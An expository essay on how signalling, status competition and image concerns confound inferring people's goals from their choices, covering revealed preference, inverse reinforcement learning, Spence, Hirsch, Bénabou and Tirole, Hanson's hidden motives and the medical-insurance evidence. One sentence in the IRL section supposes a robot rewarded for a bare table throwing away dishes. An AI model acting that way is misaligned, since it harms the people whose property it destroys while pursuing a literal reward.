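# Signalling and status competition as confounds when inferring people's goals from their actions

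## Inferring goals from actions, and where signalling and status come in

People learn much of what they know about one another's goals by watching what others do. A woman who pays extra for a larger flat presumably wants the space, and a student who reads past midnight presumably wants to learn the subject, or at least to pass. Economists have turned this kind of inference into a formal method, and computer scientists have built their own version so that machines can infer what people want. Both methods treat an action as evidence that the person values its results. But people also act to impress others and to keep up with those around them, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that they often hide such motives even from themselves. The woman may have chosen the flat mainly because it is bigger than her sister's, and someone who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether she wanted the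 space or the status.

### Preferences from choices

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what someone wants from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, hoping to rid economics of claims about mental states by defining a preference as a pattern in a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists largely declined to go that far but kept the technique. In the simplest version, an observer records what a person picks from various menus. If she picks X when Y is also available, the observer counts X as at least as good as Y for her. If she also never picks Y when X is available, the observer counts X as strictly better. With enough menus, the observer can rank all the options, provided that her choices are consistent. The usual test is that if she once picks X when Y is available, she never picks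 Y without also picking X when both are available.

Polite people can fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who takes nothing when her host offers her the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange. If her choices reflected only her taste in fruit, she would prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, which is a contradiction. Her taste doesn't change, but she declines the last piece because taking it looks greedy. An observer who knew both choices could tell from the contradiction that something besides taste was involved, but one who saw only the first would conclude that Erna does not care for apples.

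### Inverse reinforcement learning

The computer scientists' version grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. For a driver, the state might be the current junction and the traffic, the action might be a turn, and the reward might fall with every minute on the road and rise a little for a pleasant view. The program looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that earns the highest expected total reward after discounting.

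Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a driver's turns. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early methods for computing a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. They found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so they added rules of thumb for choosing one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these estimates were 16 to 24 percent better by the study's measure of quality.

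Real drivers do not take the best road every time, so the observer needs a rule that allows for some scatter. The usual one is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its worth:

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / Σ exp(U(a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions, and U(a) is everything the action is worth to the person, including what it leads to later. If two roads are equally good, the driver takes each half the time. If one is better by 1.1 units, she takes it about three times in four, and if it is better by 3 units, about nineteen times in twenty. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, multiply U(a) by another number, the inverse temperature. When that number is large, the person almost always picks the best action, and when it is zero, she picks at random.

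Economists derived the same formula differently. In their account, the driver always chooses what is best for her at that moment, but she responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. Under a particular assumption about how those influences vary, her choices follow the softmax rule. An observer can also use the rule in reverse to infer worth from choices, because the logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals the difference in worth between the two actions. An observer who sees three trips by the coast road for every one by the motorway can conclude that the coast road is worth 1.1 units more to this driver. The observer cannot tell from the formula why she prefers it, and if she takes the coast road because her passenger thinks motorways are vulgar, the 1.1 units include that motive too.

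Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, have taken up IRL because specifying goals by hand tends to go wrong. Rawat and Rust cite the complaint of Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A robot rewarded for a bare table may throw away the dishes. People's behaviour reflects many preferences they would never think to list, such as wanting to keep their dishes. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed as a general principle that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as its main evidence.

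A machine that simply copied people would copy their mistakes too. IRL can produce better behaviour than the behaviour it learns from. In simulations, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis accurately recovered the preferences of an agent that pursued them imperfectly, then computed a policy that served those preferences better than the agent's own behaviour had. This is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also makes errors in the recovered reward more harmful. If that reward includes a wish to outshine the neighbours, a capable machine will pursue that goal.

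### Signalling

Signalling is acting so that others infer a trait they cannot observe directly, such as wealth, loyalty or ability. Economists' standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In a small version of it, half the applicants for a job will produce 1 unit and half will produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can buy education, which in this model does not affect their output. y units of education cost a less productive person y in money, time and effort, and a more productive person half as much. The employer believes that applicants with at least some threshold amount of education will produce 2 and the rest will produce 1, and sets wages to match.

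Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A less productive applicant can skip education and earn 1, or get it and keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he skips it. A more productive applicant can earn 1 without education or keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with it, so he enrols. The employer then finds that the educated hires produce 2 and the others 1, as expected, and has no reason to change the wages. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups this way. Below 1, the less productive applicants would enrol too, and above 2, nobody would.

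Spence's critical assumption is that a signal separates people only if it costs less for those who have more of the trait. If education cost both kinds of applicant the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree. An expensive watch can similarly advertise wealth because its price is a greater burden on a poor buyer than on a rich one.

In Spence's model, signalling leaves both groups of applicants worse off. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. Yet no applicant can do better by changing course alone. Nobody in the model likes education, but an observer who knew what the students spent on it, and nothing about the employer's beliefs, would have to conclude that they valued learning at 0.75 or more. Asking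 the students might not help either, because a person acquiring an education, Spence remarks, "need not think of himself as signaling".

### Positional goods and local status

A degree in Spence's model is worth having only because half the applicants lack one. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value to their owner depends on how much of them others have. Senior jobs and secluded cottages are positional, and so is education to the extent that people want it for access to better jobs. Hirsch argued that economic growth cannot supply positional goods to everyone, although it can supply everyone with more of an ordinary good such as bread.

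The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people care mostly about their standing among colleagues and neighbours, whom they see every day and compete with for the same houses, school places and promotions. They hardly compare themselves with the rich of another country. Frank found support in wages, which tend to vary less within a firm than productivity does. This would happen if the best workers gave up some pay in return for ranking high among their colleagues, and the weakest received a little extra for ranking low. The wage evidence is suggestive at best, because firms may have other reasons to even out pay, such as avoiding conflict among staff. But people could still judge their standing against a reference group, the particular people they compare themselves with, even if Frank's explanation of wages were wrong.

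People compare their status locally, which makes it harder for an observer to infer their goals from what they buy. The same car can give its owner the highest status on one street and the lowest on the next, so two people with identical tastes may value it quite differently. If every household on a street trades up at once, they all have better cars and less money but the same standing as before.

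### Three motives that look alike

Looking good, ranking high and fitting in are different motives. People probably talk of them as one because the same thing, such as an expensive car, can be both a signal and a positional good.

The image motive is the part of a choice that depends on what an audience will think. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model it for good deeds such as giving blood. In their model, a person weighs her concern for the cause, any payment, the burden of taking part and the effect on her reputation, which improves if observers think her public-spirited and suffers if they think her greedy. Reputation counts for more when others are more likely to see the deed, more people will hear of it or they will remember it longer. Observers give less credit for a deed that brings in money or applause. The audience can also be the person herself,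 looking back later and judging her character by what she did. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many apparent altruists chose ignorance and then behaved selfishly, which makes sense if they had been acting partly to protect their opinion of themselves.

People can be motivated by rank even without an audience. For example, an employee who discovers by accident that a colleague earns more than she does may work weekends to close the gap, even though nobody else knows about it or thinks less of her for it.

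Conformity is the wish to be like others. In a 1994 model by Douglas Bernheim, people act to show that their tastes are close to the mainstream. This is still an image motive, but the audience rewards seeming average. Bénabou and Tirole contrast it with generosity, where a person wants to seem as generous as possible and gains nothing by seeming average. Other copying has nothing to do with image. For example, a tourist who picks the crowded restaurant may just be guessing that the locals know where the food is good.

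A wish for rank is easy to confuse with a wish to fit in. When the man with the smallest car on the street buys a bigger one, either could be the reason. The choice made by the man with the biggest car is more informative, because a wish to fit in would push him towards a smaller car, closer to his neighbours', and a wish for rank would not.

### The confound, and a sum with three parts

A confound is a cause that an observer overlooks, crediting its effect to something else. Suppose a woman chooses a large car over a small one, and a friend concludes that she wanted more space. She may have, but she may also have wanted her clients to think she was successful, or to stop having the shabbiest car on her road.

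The friend cannot settle it by asking people either. Bénabou and Tirole cite an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson. Respondents ranked environmental performance near the top of what mattered to them in a car and social status near the bottom. When asked what really mattered to their neighbours, they reversed the order. Car dealers gave answers in between. People are flattering themselves, being unfair to their neighbours, or both, and we cannot tell from the survey alone how much each contributes.

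The worth of an action can be split so that each motive has its own place:

U(a) = private value + image weight × expected opinion of the audience + rank weight × standing in the reference group

Private value is what the action is worth to the person apart from its effect on what others think of her and on her standing. The two weights measure how much she cares about each of these effects, and either can be zero. The first two terms follow Bénabou and Tirole, except that private value combines their intrinsic and material payoffs. The third term has no counterpart in their model and draws on Hirsch and Frank. Conformity of the kind Bernheim describes belongs in the image term. A tourist who copies the locals' choice of restaurant wants good food, so her copying belongs under private value.

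In an invented example, the small car's private value to the woman is 1.0 higher than the large car's, because it is cheaper and easier to park. The large car adds 0.8 through her clients' opinion of her and 1.3 through her standing on the road. Its total value to her is therefore 1.1 higher, and under the softmax rule a woman like her buys it about three times in four. An observer who applies the rule in reverse gets the 1.1 exactly right. But if he takes it for her private value, he has the sign wrong, and he will expect her to buy the large car even on a road where nobody knows her and everyone drives a small one.

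Economists estimate preferences for cars, and governments may act on the results. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who inferred Danish motorists' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study found that lowering that tax and raising the one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. But to the extent that people buy new cars for status, this kind of calculation would count each buyer's gain in status and miss their neighbours' loss.

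## Hanson's account of hidden motives and how to test it

People seldom say that they are trying to impress others, so an observer who wants to correct for this motive first needs some other reason to suspect it. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, and Robin Hanson offer a method for finding such motives. They call a motive hidden if it explains what people do but people don't admit to it, often not even to themselves.

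Their argument follows much the same pattern in each chapter. They start with the motive people usually give for an activity, such as going to school to learn, and collect facts it doesn't explain. Then they propose another motive, usually a less flattering one, and try to show that it explains the facts better. In *Robin Hanson*, an Ideas Having Sex podcast interview, Hanson recalls that he collected such oddities for years, and that many of them made sense once he dropped his assumptions about what the activity was for.

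The last step explains why people don't admit these motives. Communities can police acts such as killing fairly well, but they also have norms about intentions, such as planning to seduce a neighbour's spouse, which they have to guess at. Someone who passes off a selfish intention as a kind one gets what he wants without the blame. But lying is difficult, and liars who are caught suffer for it. Simler and Hanson argue that people therefore evolved to deceive themselves, because someone who believes his own kind explanation is more convincing and has an excuse ready if challenged.

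Hanson had put the thesis more bluntly in a 2008 blog post, reprinted in the collection *Our Motives*. The post opens with fourteen slogans, including "Medicine isn't about Health" and "School isn't about Learning". He explains them as the milder claim that some other function drives each activity more than the one usually given, so a patient may care a lot about health and still care more about something else.

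The book's subjects include conversation, charity, politics and consumption. If people talked mainly to trade information, they would be keener to listen than to speak, and they would remember who owed them a good tip. Mostly they compete to speak, and Hanson thinks they are showing off how much they know and how quickly they can use it. Donors to charity rarely check what their money achieved. High school students campaign eagerly for class president with little idea what policies a class president could influence, which Hanson reads as a contest over whose friends will rank highest. Makers of luxury cars advertise to millions of people who will never be able to afford one, which makes sense if buyers are partly paying for those people to recognise the car.

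Each of these also has an ordinary explanation. Donors may trust the charity, and a car maker may be unable to target its advertisements any better. The method's value depends on how well it does when someone works through a single case in detail. Hanson has done that most fully for medicine.

### Medicine as a way of showing care

When Charles II of England fell ill in February 1685, his physicians made him swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp, attached pigeon droppings to his feet and gave him forty drops of ooze from a dead man's skull. The public received regular reports of the treatment, for reassurance, but the king died within days. *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) uses the story to introduce an interview with Hanson. The physicians presumably believed in some of the treatment, but it also showed that they cared, and they would have looked as though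 they didn't if they had let the king rest.

Hanson's *Showing that you care* (2008) begins with several puzzles. People help friends and relatives with medical care more readily than with other things, and want others to see them doing it. They are more interested in public signs of a doctor's quality than in private ones. Extra medical spending improves health little compared with other influences. Within a country, richer people spend a smaller share of their income on medicine, yet richer countries spend a larger share.

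He then looks for a few assumptions that would produce all of this. He supposes that our ancestors gained status by having allies, cared about those who stayed allies, and could not be sure who would stay. A person too sick to hunt learned a lot about who was loyal from seeing who brought food. Allies therefore had a reason to help conspicuously, and to give more than someone pretending to care would think worthwhile. This has the same structure as Spence's model of education, with loyalty in place of productivity. It also explains why the help need not work very well, because the patient and the onlookers judge the helper by what they can all see, such as how much he gave up. Facts about the quality of the help that only he knows don't improve his reputation. Hanson thinks people still follow these habits when they press a parent to see another specialist. He estimates that the assumptions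 account for the puzzles "moderately well".

Hanson's account fits the puzzle about rich people and rich countries. A family must spend more to look devoted when other families spend more, so the amount needed rises with the wealth of the country. Other explanations fit too. For example, richer countries can buy treatments that poorer ones can't.

### The RAND experiment

Hanson bases his claim that extra medicine does little to improve health mostly on an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises it. Between 1971 and 1982, RAND recruited 2,750 families, totalling more than 7,700 people under 65, and randomly assigned them to insurance plans for three to five years. Some families received all their care free, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of each bill, up to a yearly limit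 of $1,000 or a set share of their income.

Families who paid 95 percent of the cost of their medical care spent about 30 percent less on it than families with free care, mainly because they went to the doctor less often. The share of adults who sought help was about a third lower under cost sharing, both for acute conditions that doctors could treat very effectively and for conditions that treatment rarely helps. In a typical year, 28 percent of adults with free care sought help for a highly treatable acute condition, against 19 percent of those who shared the cost. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11 and 7 percent.

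Yet for most participants the extra care had no measurable effect on health. The exceptions were among the poorest and sickest 6 percent, who did better under free care on 4 of 30 conditions, including high blood pressure and eyesight. Hanson sets these aside in Cato Unbound's *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007). He dismisses the eyesight result because he considers glasses physics rather than medicine. As for blood pressure, the improvement across the whole sample would arise by luck about 3 times in 100, and the researchers checked some thirty measures. If none of the thirty had really changed, and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would look that good is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. Hanson concludes that Americans could halve their medical spending with little harm to their health.

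The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed this reading in 2024. His *Response to Hanson On Health Care* cites a separate RAND paper that examined the blood pressure result more closely, found that it held up, and found related effects that were less likely to be due to chance. Brook and colleagues' account gives him some support, because there is no reason a chance improvement would be concentrated among poor patients who already had high blood pressure. Alexander also objects that many of RAND's measures, such as weight, concerned problems for which doctors in the 1970s had no good drugs, so extra visits could hardly have helped.

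Uneven participation may also have biased the experiment. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, found that 88 percent of people offered free care completed the study, against 63 percent of those offered the 95 percent plan. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. After adjusting for this, they still found that people who paid more used less care, but the difference could be much smaller than RAND had reported. They didn't re-examine health effects, partly because the public data are incomplete. If free care led people to use only a little more medical care, the lack of a visible health gain is less surprising.

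Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Alexander thought Hanson believed that medicine doesn't work. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson replied that he only doubts marginal medicine, meaning the care people get when it is cheap or plentiful but otherwise forgo. He quoted the book, which credits vaccines and emergency care with saving many lives. Alexander asked how anyone could cut the marginal half without cutting antibiotics. In his *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson suggested some rules of thumb, such as declining a treatment that the doctor recommends only weakly, or one the patient wouldn't buy with her own money. In *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander apologised and called this "pretty reasonable", though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

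### Oregon, and a letter from the tax office

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to hand out places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, and researchers compared winners with losers over two years. Winners had less medical debt and felt healthier, but their blood pressure and blood sugar did not measurably improve. Hanson points out that most of the improvement in how they felt came before they received any treatment, so relief at having insurance probably explains a lot of it.

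Alexander answers that the study was too small to detect the improvement doctors would expect. For example, insurance put roughly 5 percent more of the group on diabetes drugs, which lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about 1 point. The average across the whole group should then fall by 0.05 points, but the study's margin of error was about 0.1, so the effect could have gone undetected even if the drugs worked as expected. Detection was also harder because only 30 percent of the lottery's winners ended up with insurance, according to a post by Hanson that Reihan Salam quoted in *National Review*.

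A much larger experiment came about when the American tax authority wrote to households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, urging them to get some. It randomly chose 0.6 million of the 4.5 million households on its list to receive no letter. In *Health Insurance and Mortality*, Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2020) found that the letters led more people to enrol, and that deaths over the next two years among people aged 45 to 64 fell by about 0.06 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 1,648 people in that age group who were sent a letter.

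Hanson doubts this result. It would arise by chance only 1 time in 100 for that age range, but for the paper's five other age ranges the figure runs from 4 to 32 in 100. He also notes that in the paper's preferred estimate, each month of insurance cuts deaths by about 10 percent. Over two years that compounds to a thirteenfold difference between the insured and the uninsured, which people would surely have noticed.

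Goldin replied in a letter that Alexander published. He said his team had picked the age range because deaths are rarer among younger people and the experiment's letters persuaded fewer of them to enrol, so including them mostly adds noise. He also cautioned against assuming that the twentieth month of insurance does as much good as the first. He thinks the experiment gives strong evidence that insurance saves lives, but weak evidence about how many lives it saves.

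Goldin finds another check more convincing than the headline figure. The letters also went to people who had already found insurance before the letters arrived, and the death rate did not change in that group.

Goldin's letter also cited *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, which studied Americans joining Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Their first-year drug budget depends on their birth month. When the budget was $100 a month smaller, people bought fewer drugs and their death rate rose by about 14 percent. The patients at highest risk of a heart attack cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought that stopping their medicines for up to a month could do serious harm. This is a problem for Hanson's advice to skip whatever one wouldn't pay for because, at least for these drugs, patients' willingness to pay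 is a poor guide to which treatments keep them alive.

Some extra medicine probably saves lives, and much of it probably does little. But even if Hanson were right about all of these studies, we could infer little from them about why people go to the doctor. If care is free, a patient who cares only about her health goes whenever she expects the visit to do her any good. If she pays 95 percent of the bill, she goes only when she expects a benefit worth the money. She therefore skips the visits she expects to help her least, even though she isn't trying to impress anyone.

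The case for signalling therefore has to rest on the other puzzles, especially people's lack of curiosity. Simler and Hanson observe that patients seldom get second opinions or ask a hospital for its outcome statistics. A patient who wanted only to get well, and knew how little she knew, should want both. She might not ask because she trusts her doctor or fears offending him, but not asking is at least some evidence about her goals.

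### What a wage premium reveals about students

Education looks more promising, because economists have tried to measure how much of its payoff comes from signalling. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, argues in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that employers pay graduates mainly for what a degree reveals about them, such as intelligence and a willingness to do dull work on time. He attributes about 80 percent of the payoff to signalling. Finishing a degree raises pay far more than completing any earlier year, although students presumably don't learn most of the material in the last few months. Students also cheer when a lecturer cancels a class they have paid for. The jump in pay at graduation may not come from signalling, though, because dropouts may differ from graduates in ways employers would have discovered anyway. Caplan's 80 percent is a judgement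 based on many such facts rather than the result of any single study.

*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) used Norwegian wage records to estimate how much of the return to schooling comes from signalling. Employers have to guess a school leaver's ability from her schooling, but after some years they know what she can do and pay her accordingly. Whatever an extra year of school still adds to her wage late in her career should therefore reflect real productivity. The study relied on reforms that raised the school leaving age in different places at different times, because abler people tend to choose more schooling, which would distort a simple comparison. It estimated that a year of schooling raised productivity by 5 percent and brought the student a return of 7.2 percent over her working life, which means that about 70 percent of the return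 came from skill and 30 percent from signalling.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of schooling. Norway's reforms added years at the lower end of the school system, where children learn things most jobs need, while Caplan's estimate covers the United States and includes university.

Neither figure measures what share of anyone's motives is signalling. Three students might take the same chemistry degree and later earn the same wage premium, 30 percent of it for the signal. One might enroll for the money without knowing why employers pay more, another for love of chemistry, with or without the premium, and the third because her parents tell their friends about it. The economist's split is the same for all three, and the third student's main motive, image, doesn't appear in her wages at all.

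Norway shows the problem most clearly. The estimate there is based on people who stayed in school only because a change in the law required it, so the premium they later earned can't have been their reason for staying.

Removing the signal and seeing who leaves would be a better test of what students want. If employers acquired a cheap and accurate test of ability, the 30 percent would disappear, and some students would no longer think the degree worth the trouble. The share who left would depend on how much else they got from university, so it could be far above or far below 30 percent.

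### Does the account fit any fact?

Critics often complain that Hanson's theory can explain anything. In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked him how much human behaviour comes down to signalling, and Hanson said "well over 90 percent" in a rich society. When Cowen asked about introverts, Hanson suggested that they too are signalling, by showing that they hide little and can be trusted. His example of behaviour that has little to do with signalling was scratching one's backside. He has also stretched his theory of medicine to cover placebos, suggesting in *Placebos Show Care* that they help because they reassure patients that someone is looking after them. If going to a party and staying at home are both signals, knowing that someone is signalling doesn't help an observer predict which she will do.

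Hanson's best defence is that his detailed accounts commit him to more than the slogan does. In medicine, he claims that friends and relatives who help a patient are signalling loyalty to the patient and their other allies. He told Cowen that helpers ignore whether a treatment works because the people they want to impress can't tell either. This gives him a testable prediction that helpers would start to look for good treatment if those people learned to recognise it. If a city published each hospital's death rates in a form that everybody understood, and families went on choosing hospitals exactly as before, that would count against him.

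These details matter because a rival account also treats useless medicine as a signal, but one sent by the patient. *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, by de Barra, Cownden and Jansson, starts from the fact that sick people need others to look after them, which tempts healthy people to fake illness for the same care. In their model, agreeing to be bled or blistered proves that a patient needs help, because a faker wouldn't go through that for a few days in bed.

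Charles II's treatment fits both theories, and calling it "signalling" doesn't distinguish them. They differ over treatments that are expensive but painless, which show a helper's devotion but not the patient's need. Modern patients and their families pay a great deal for anaesthetics and comfortable rooms, which suggests that de Barra and colleagues' model explains more about the history of medicine than about hospitals today.

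Alexander offers a simpler explanation, which is that people buy medicine because much of it works, and buy some that doesn't because they aren't scientists and can't tell the difference. This fits the RAND patients who cut back on good and bad care alike, and the old people who stopped taking their heart drugs. Hanson replies that overuse of medicine is found in too many times and places to be a simple mistake. But some mistakes last because experience never corrects them. Most illnesses pass by themselves, so nearly any treatment appears to work, and a frightened patient isn't inclined to try going without. Ignorance doesn't explain as easily why people turn down information that would correct it, so their lack of interest in outcome statistics matters more to Hanson's case than the RAND results do.

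### Authentic desires

The other common objection is that people simply do what they feel like doing. A son who rushes his mother to hospital is frightened for her, and it seems perverse to tell him he is managing his reputation.

In *Authentic Signals*, Hanson responds by comparing signalling to eating. People eat because they are hungry, but nobody minds being told that they eat because they would otherwise starve. Hunger is the proximate cause, which motivates the person at the time, while the need for nutrition is a distal cause, which explains why people feel hunger at all. Hanson means his theories as distal explanations. He suspects that people resist them because boasting is bad manners, so being told that they are signalling sounds like an accusation.

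The analogy defends Hanson's biology well, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to use his theory to find out what people want. One of his readers objected in the comments that the function of a behaviour differs from the motive for it, and that the book's Amazon description, which mentions "our own ugly motives", encourages people to think Hanson is explaining motives. Caplan, writing on Econlib, proposed looking at what people do when a desire conflicts with its evolved function. They generally follow the desire. Given a choice between flavour and nutrition, many will stuff themselves with food they know is bad for them, and most couples go to some trouble to have sex without having children.

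The philosopher Agnes Callard made the same point to Hanson in Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*. She said that being told her sexual desires evolved to produce children taught her nothing about them. Hanson answered that the evolutionary story explains details that the feeling does not, such as whom people find attractive, and that knowing it can change what they want, at least a little. He said that since coming to see medicine as a way of showing care, he worries less about whether he gets an appointment today or tomorrow. That may be true of him, but an observer who concluded that a couple using contraception secretly want a baby would still be mistaken, and acting on that conclusion would not help them.

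An evolved function need not be anyone's goal, because natural selection only requires that people's desires led to the right results often enough in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Those desires persist when conditions change, and people act on them whether or not the old results follow.

The frightened son may feel such fear because ancestors who visibly looked after their kin kept more allies. That evolutionary explanation doesn't settle whether he would insist on a third scan if his sisters were never going to hear about it. If he would, his concern for their opinion adds little to his choice, even if Hanson is entirely right about evolution. If he would let the matter drop, he has an image motive now, whether he knows it or not. Only this present motive, not the evolutionary one, belongs in the image term of the sum in the previous section.

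Hanson's defence against this objection therefore weakens his defence against the other one. If modern people follow ancient habits regardless of who is watching, then a son who insists on the scan in private is not evidence against the theory, and it is hard to say what would be. The version in which people respond to an audience today is the easiest to test, and it is also the one that matters for inferring their goals.

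### Signs of signalling

Hanson's work is most useful here as a list of signs of signalling. People who are signalling tend to spend more when others can see it, which experimenters can test directly by varying who is watching. They take little interest in whether the spending achieves its stated purpose. They rely on marks of quality that their audience will recognise, such as a famous hospital's name, and neglect information that only they would have. They also tolerate waste, as long as others can see how much they gave up.

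None of these signs proves a hidden motive. A family may choose the famous hospital because its name is the only evidence of quality they have, and people may give more to a public appeal because they heard of it through the publicity. Several signs together are harder to explain without one, especially when people pass up free information about results.

Even when all the signs are present, they don't show how much the signalling matters. Hanson gave his figure of "well over 90 percent" when asked for a "quick and dirty answer", and it is a guess about how much of behaviour involves signalling, not how much signalling contributes to any one choice. In the earlier example of the woman and her two cars, her clients' opinion added 0.8 to the worth of the large one. If it had added only 0.2, she would still have bought the large car more often than not, and she might still have washed it before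 every meeting.

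## How signalling and status bias an estimate of someone's goals

A few invented cases with small numbers show how far off an observer's estimate of people's goals can be if he ignores their concern for image and rank. The estimate can be too high or too low, so lowering every estimate a little won't correct the error.

### A gift made in public

An office holds a charity collection every month, and everyone can see who gives. For a typical employee, giving has a private value of −0.5, because she likes the cause but would slightly rather keep the money. Being seen to give adds 1.5. Giving is therefore worth 1.0 more to her than not giving, and the softmax rule gives the probability that she contributes:

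exp(1.0) / (1 + exp(1.0)) ≈ 0.73

If nobody could see what she did, only the −0.5 would remain, and she would give 38 percent of the time.

An analyst who works backwards from records of the public collections gets a total of log(0.73/0.27) = 1.0. If he treats this total as her private value, he makes the same mistake as the observer of the large car and gets the sign wrong. He will expect 73 percent of such employees to give through an anonymous website, but only 38 percent will. A software assistant that relied on his estimate might set up an anonymous monthly donation for her, which would leave her 0.5 worse off each month and bring her no esteem.

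He could correct his estimate with records of both public and private collections. Her log-odds of giving are 1.0 in public and −0.5 in private, so the value she places on being seen is the difference, 1.5. This calculation assumes that her private value is the same in both settings and that she has no image motive when she is alone. If giving in secret also improves her opinion of herself, the −0.5 includes that benefit, and her private value is below −0.5.

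### Two neighbours and one kind of car

Rank causes a similar error. Two neighbours are thinking of buying a car that costs 3 and has a private value of 2. Owning the better car on the street adds 2, and owning the worse one subtracts 2. If both buy or neither does, rank adds nothing. The table shows the outcome for one neighbour.

| | Neighbour buys | Neighbour doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 |
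| She doesn't buy | −2 | 0 |

She is better off by 1 if she buys, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour is in the same position, so they both buy and end up at −1. Both would have preferred that neither had bought, which would have left them at 0, but neither can bring that about alone.

An analyst who sees two people pay 3 for a car will naturally infer that it is worth more than 3 to each of them. If they follow the softmax rule instead of always choosing the best option, each buys 73 percent of the time, and the analyst will estimate the car's value at 4, twice its true value.

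He couldn't detect the rivalry in this example by checking whether she buys more often when her neighbour has bought. Buying improves her position by 1 either way, so she buys equally often in both cases, and he could easily conclude that she takes no notice of the neighbour. She would buy more often when the neighbour had bought only if falling behind mattered more to her than getting ahead. If being ahead added 1 and being behind subtracted 3, she would buy half the time when the neighbour had not bought and 88 percent of the time when the neighbour had.

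Comparing visible purchases with hidden ones doesn't help much either, because rank can matter to her without an audience, so the rank motive could be present in both. A change of reference group would reveal the mistake. If she moves to a farmhouse with no neighbours, the car is worth 2 to her and still costs 3, so she buys it 27 percent of the time, but the analyst predicts 73 percent. He makes the same mistake if she moves to a street where the other cars are so good that this one wouldn't raise her standing.

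### When the image gain depends on what everyone does

The office example treats the image gain as a fixed 1.5. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the gain varies because the audience judges people who give by comparing them with those who don't.

In the simplest version of the model, people either give or they don't, and they differ in how much they care about the cause. Everyone who cares more than a certain amount gives. The audience can't see how much any one person cares, but it knows roughly where the cutoff lies. It therefore credits each giver with the average concern of all givers, and each non-giver with the average concern of all non-givers:

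image gain = image weight × (average concern of givers − average concern of non-givers)

Bénabou and Tirole divide this gap into honour and stigma. Honour is how far the givers' average is above the population average, and stigma is how far the non-givers' average is below it. As more people give, the new givers are less devoted than the existing ones, which reduces honour, but more devoted than the people who still refuse, which increases stigma. The image gain from giving rises if stigma grows faster than honour shrinks, and falls if it grows more slowly.

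If people's concern is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two effects cancel and the gap is always 0.5, so treating the image gain as fixed is accurate. In another of the paper's examples, most people care a good deal and only a few care very little. The gap is then 1/3 when hardly anyone gives and 2/3 when nearly everyone does.

With this second population, let the image weight be 9 and the cost of giving 5. If everybody in a town gives, the audience will assume that anyone who refuses is the least caring person there. Giving therefore improves a person's reputation by 9 × 2/3 = 6, and even someone with no interest in the cause will pay 5 for that. If nobody gives, a lone giver's reputation improves by only 9 × 1/3 = 3. The most caring person in town values the gift itself at 1, so she would gain only 4 in total and also keeps her money. Two towns with identical residents can therefore settle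 into opposite habits, and no resident has a reason to change.

The residents of both towns value giving at between 0 and 1, but an analyst who ignores image will conclude that everyone in the first town values it at more than 5 and everyone in the second values it at less. When a family moves from the first town to the second, it will stop giving, and the analyst will have to suppose that its values changed. Universal giving also doesn't improve anyone's reputation, because when everybody gives, the audience credits each person with the population's average concern, just as it does when nobody gives.

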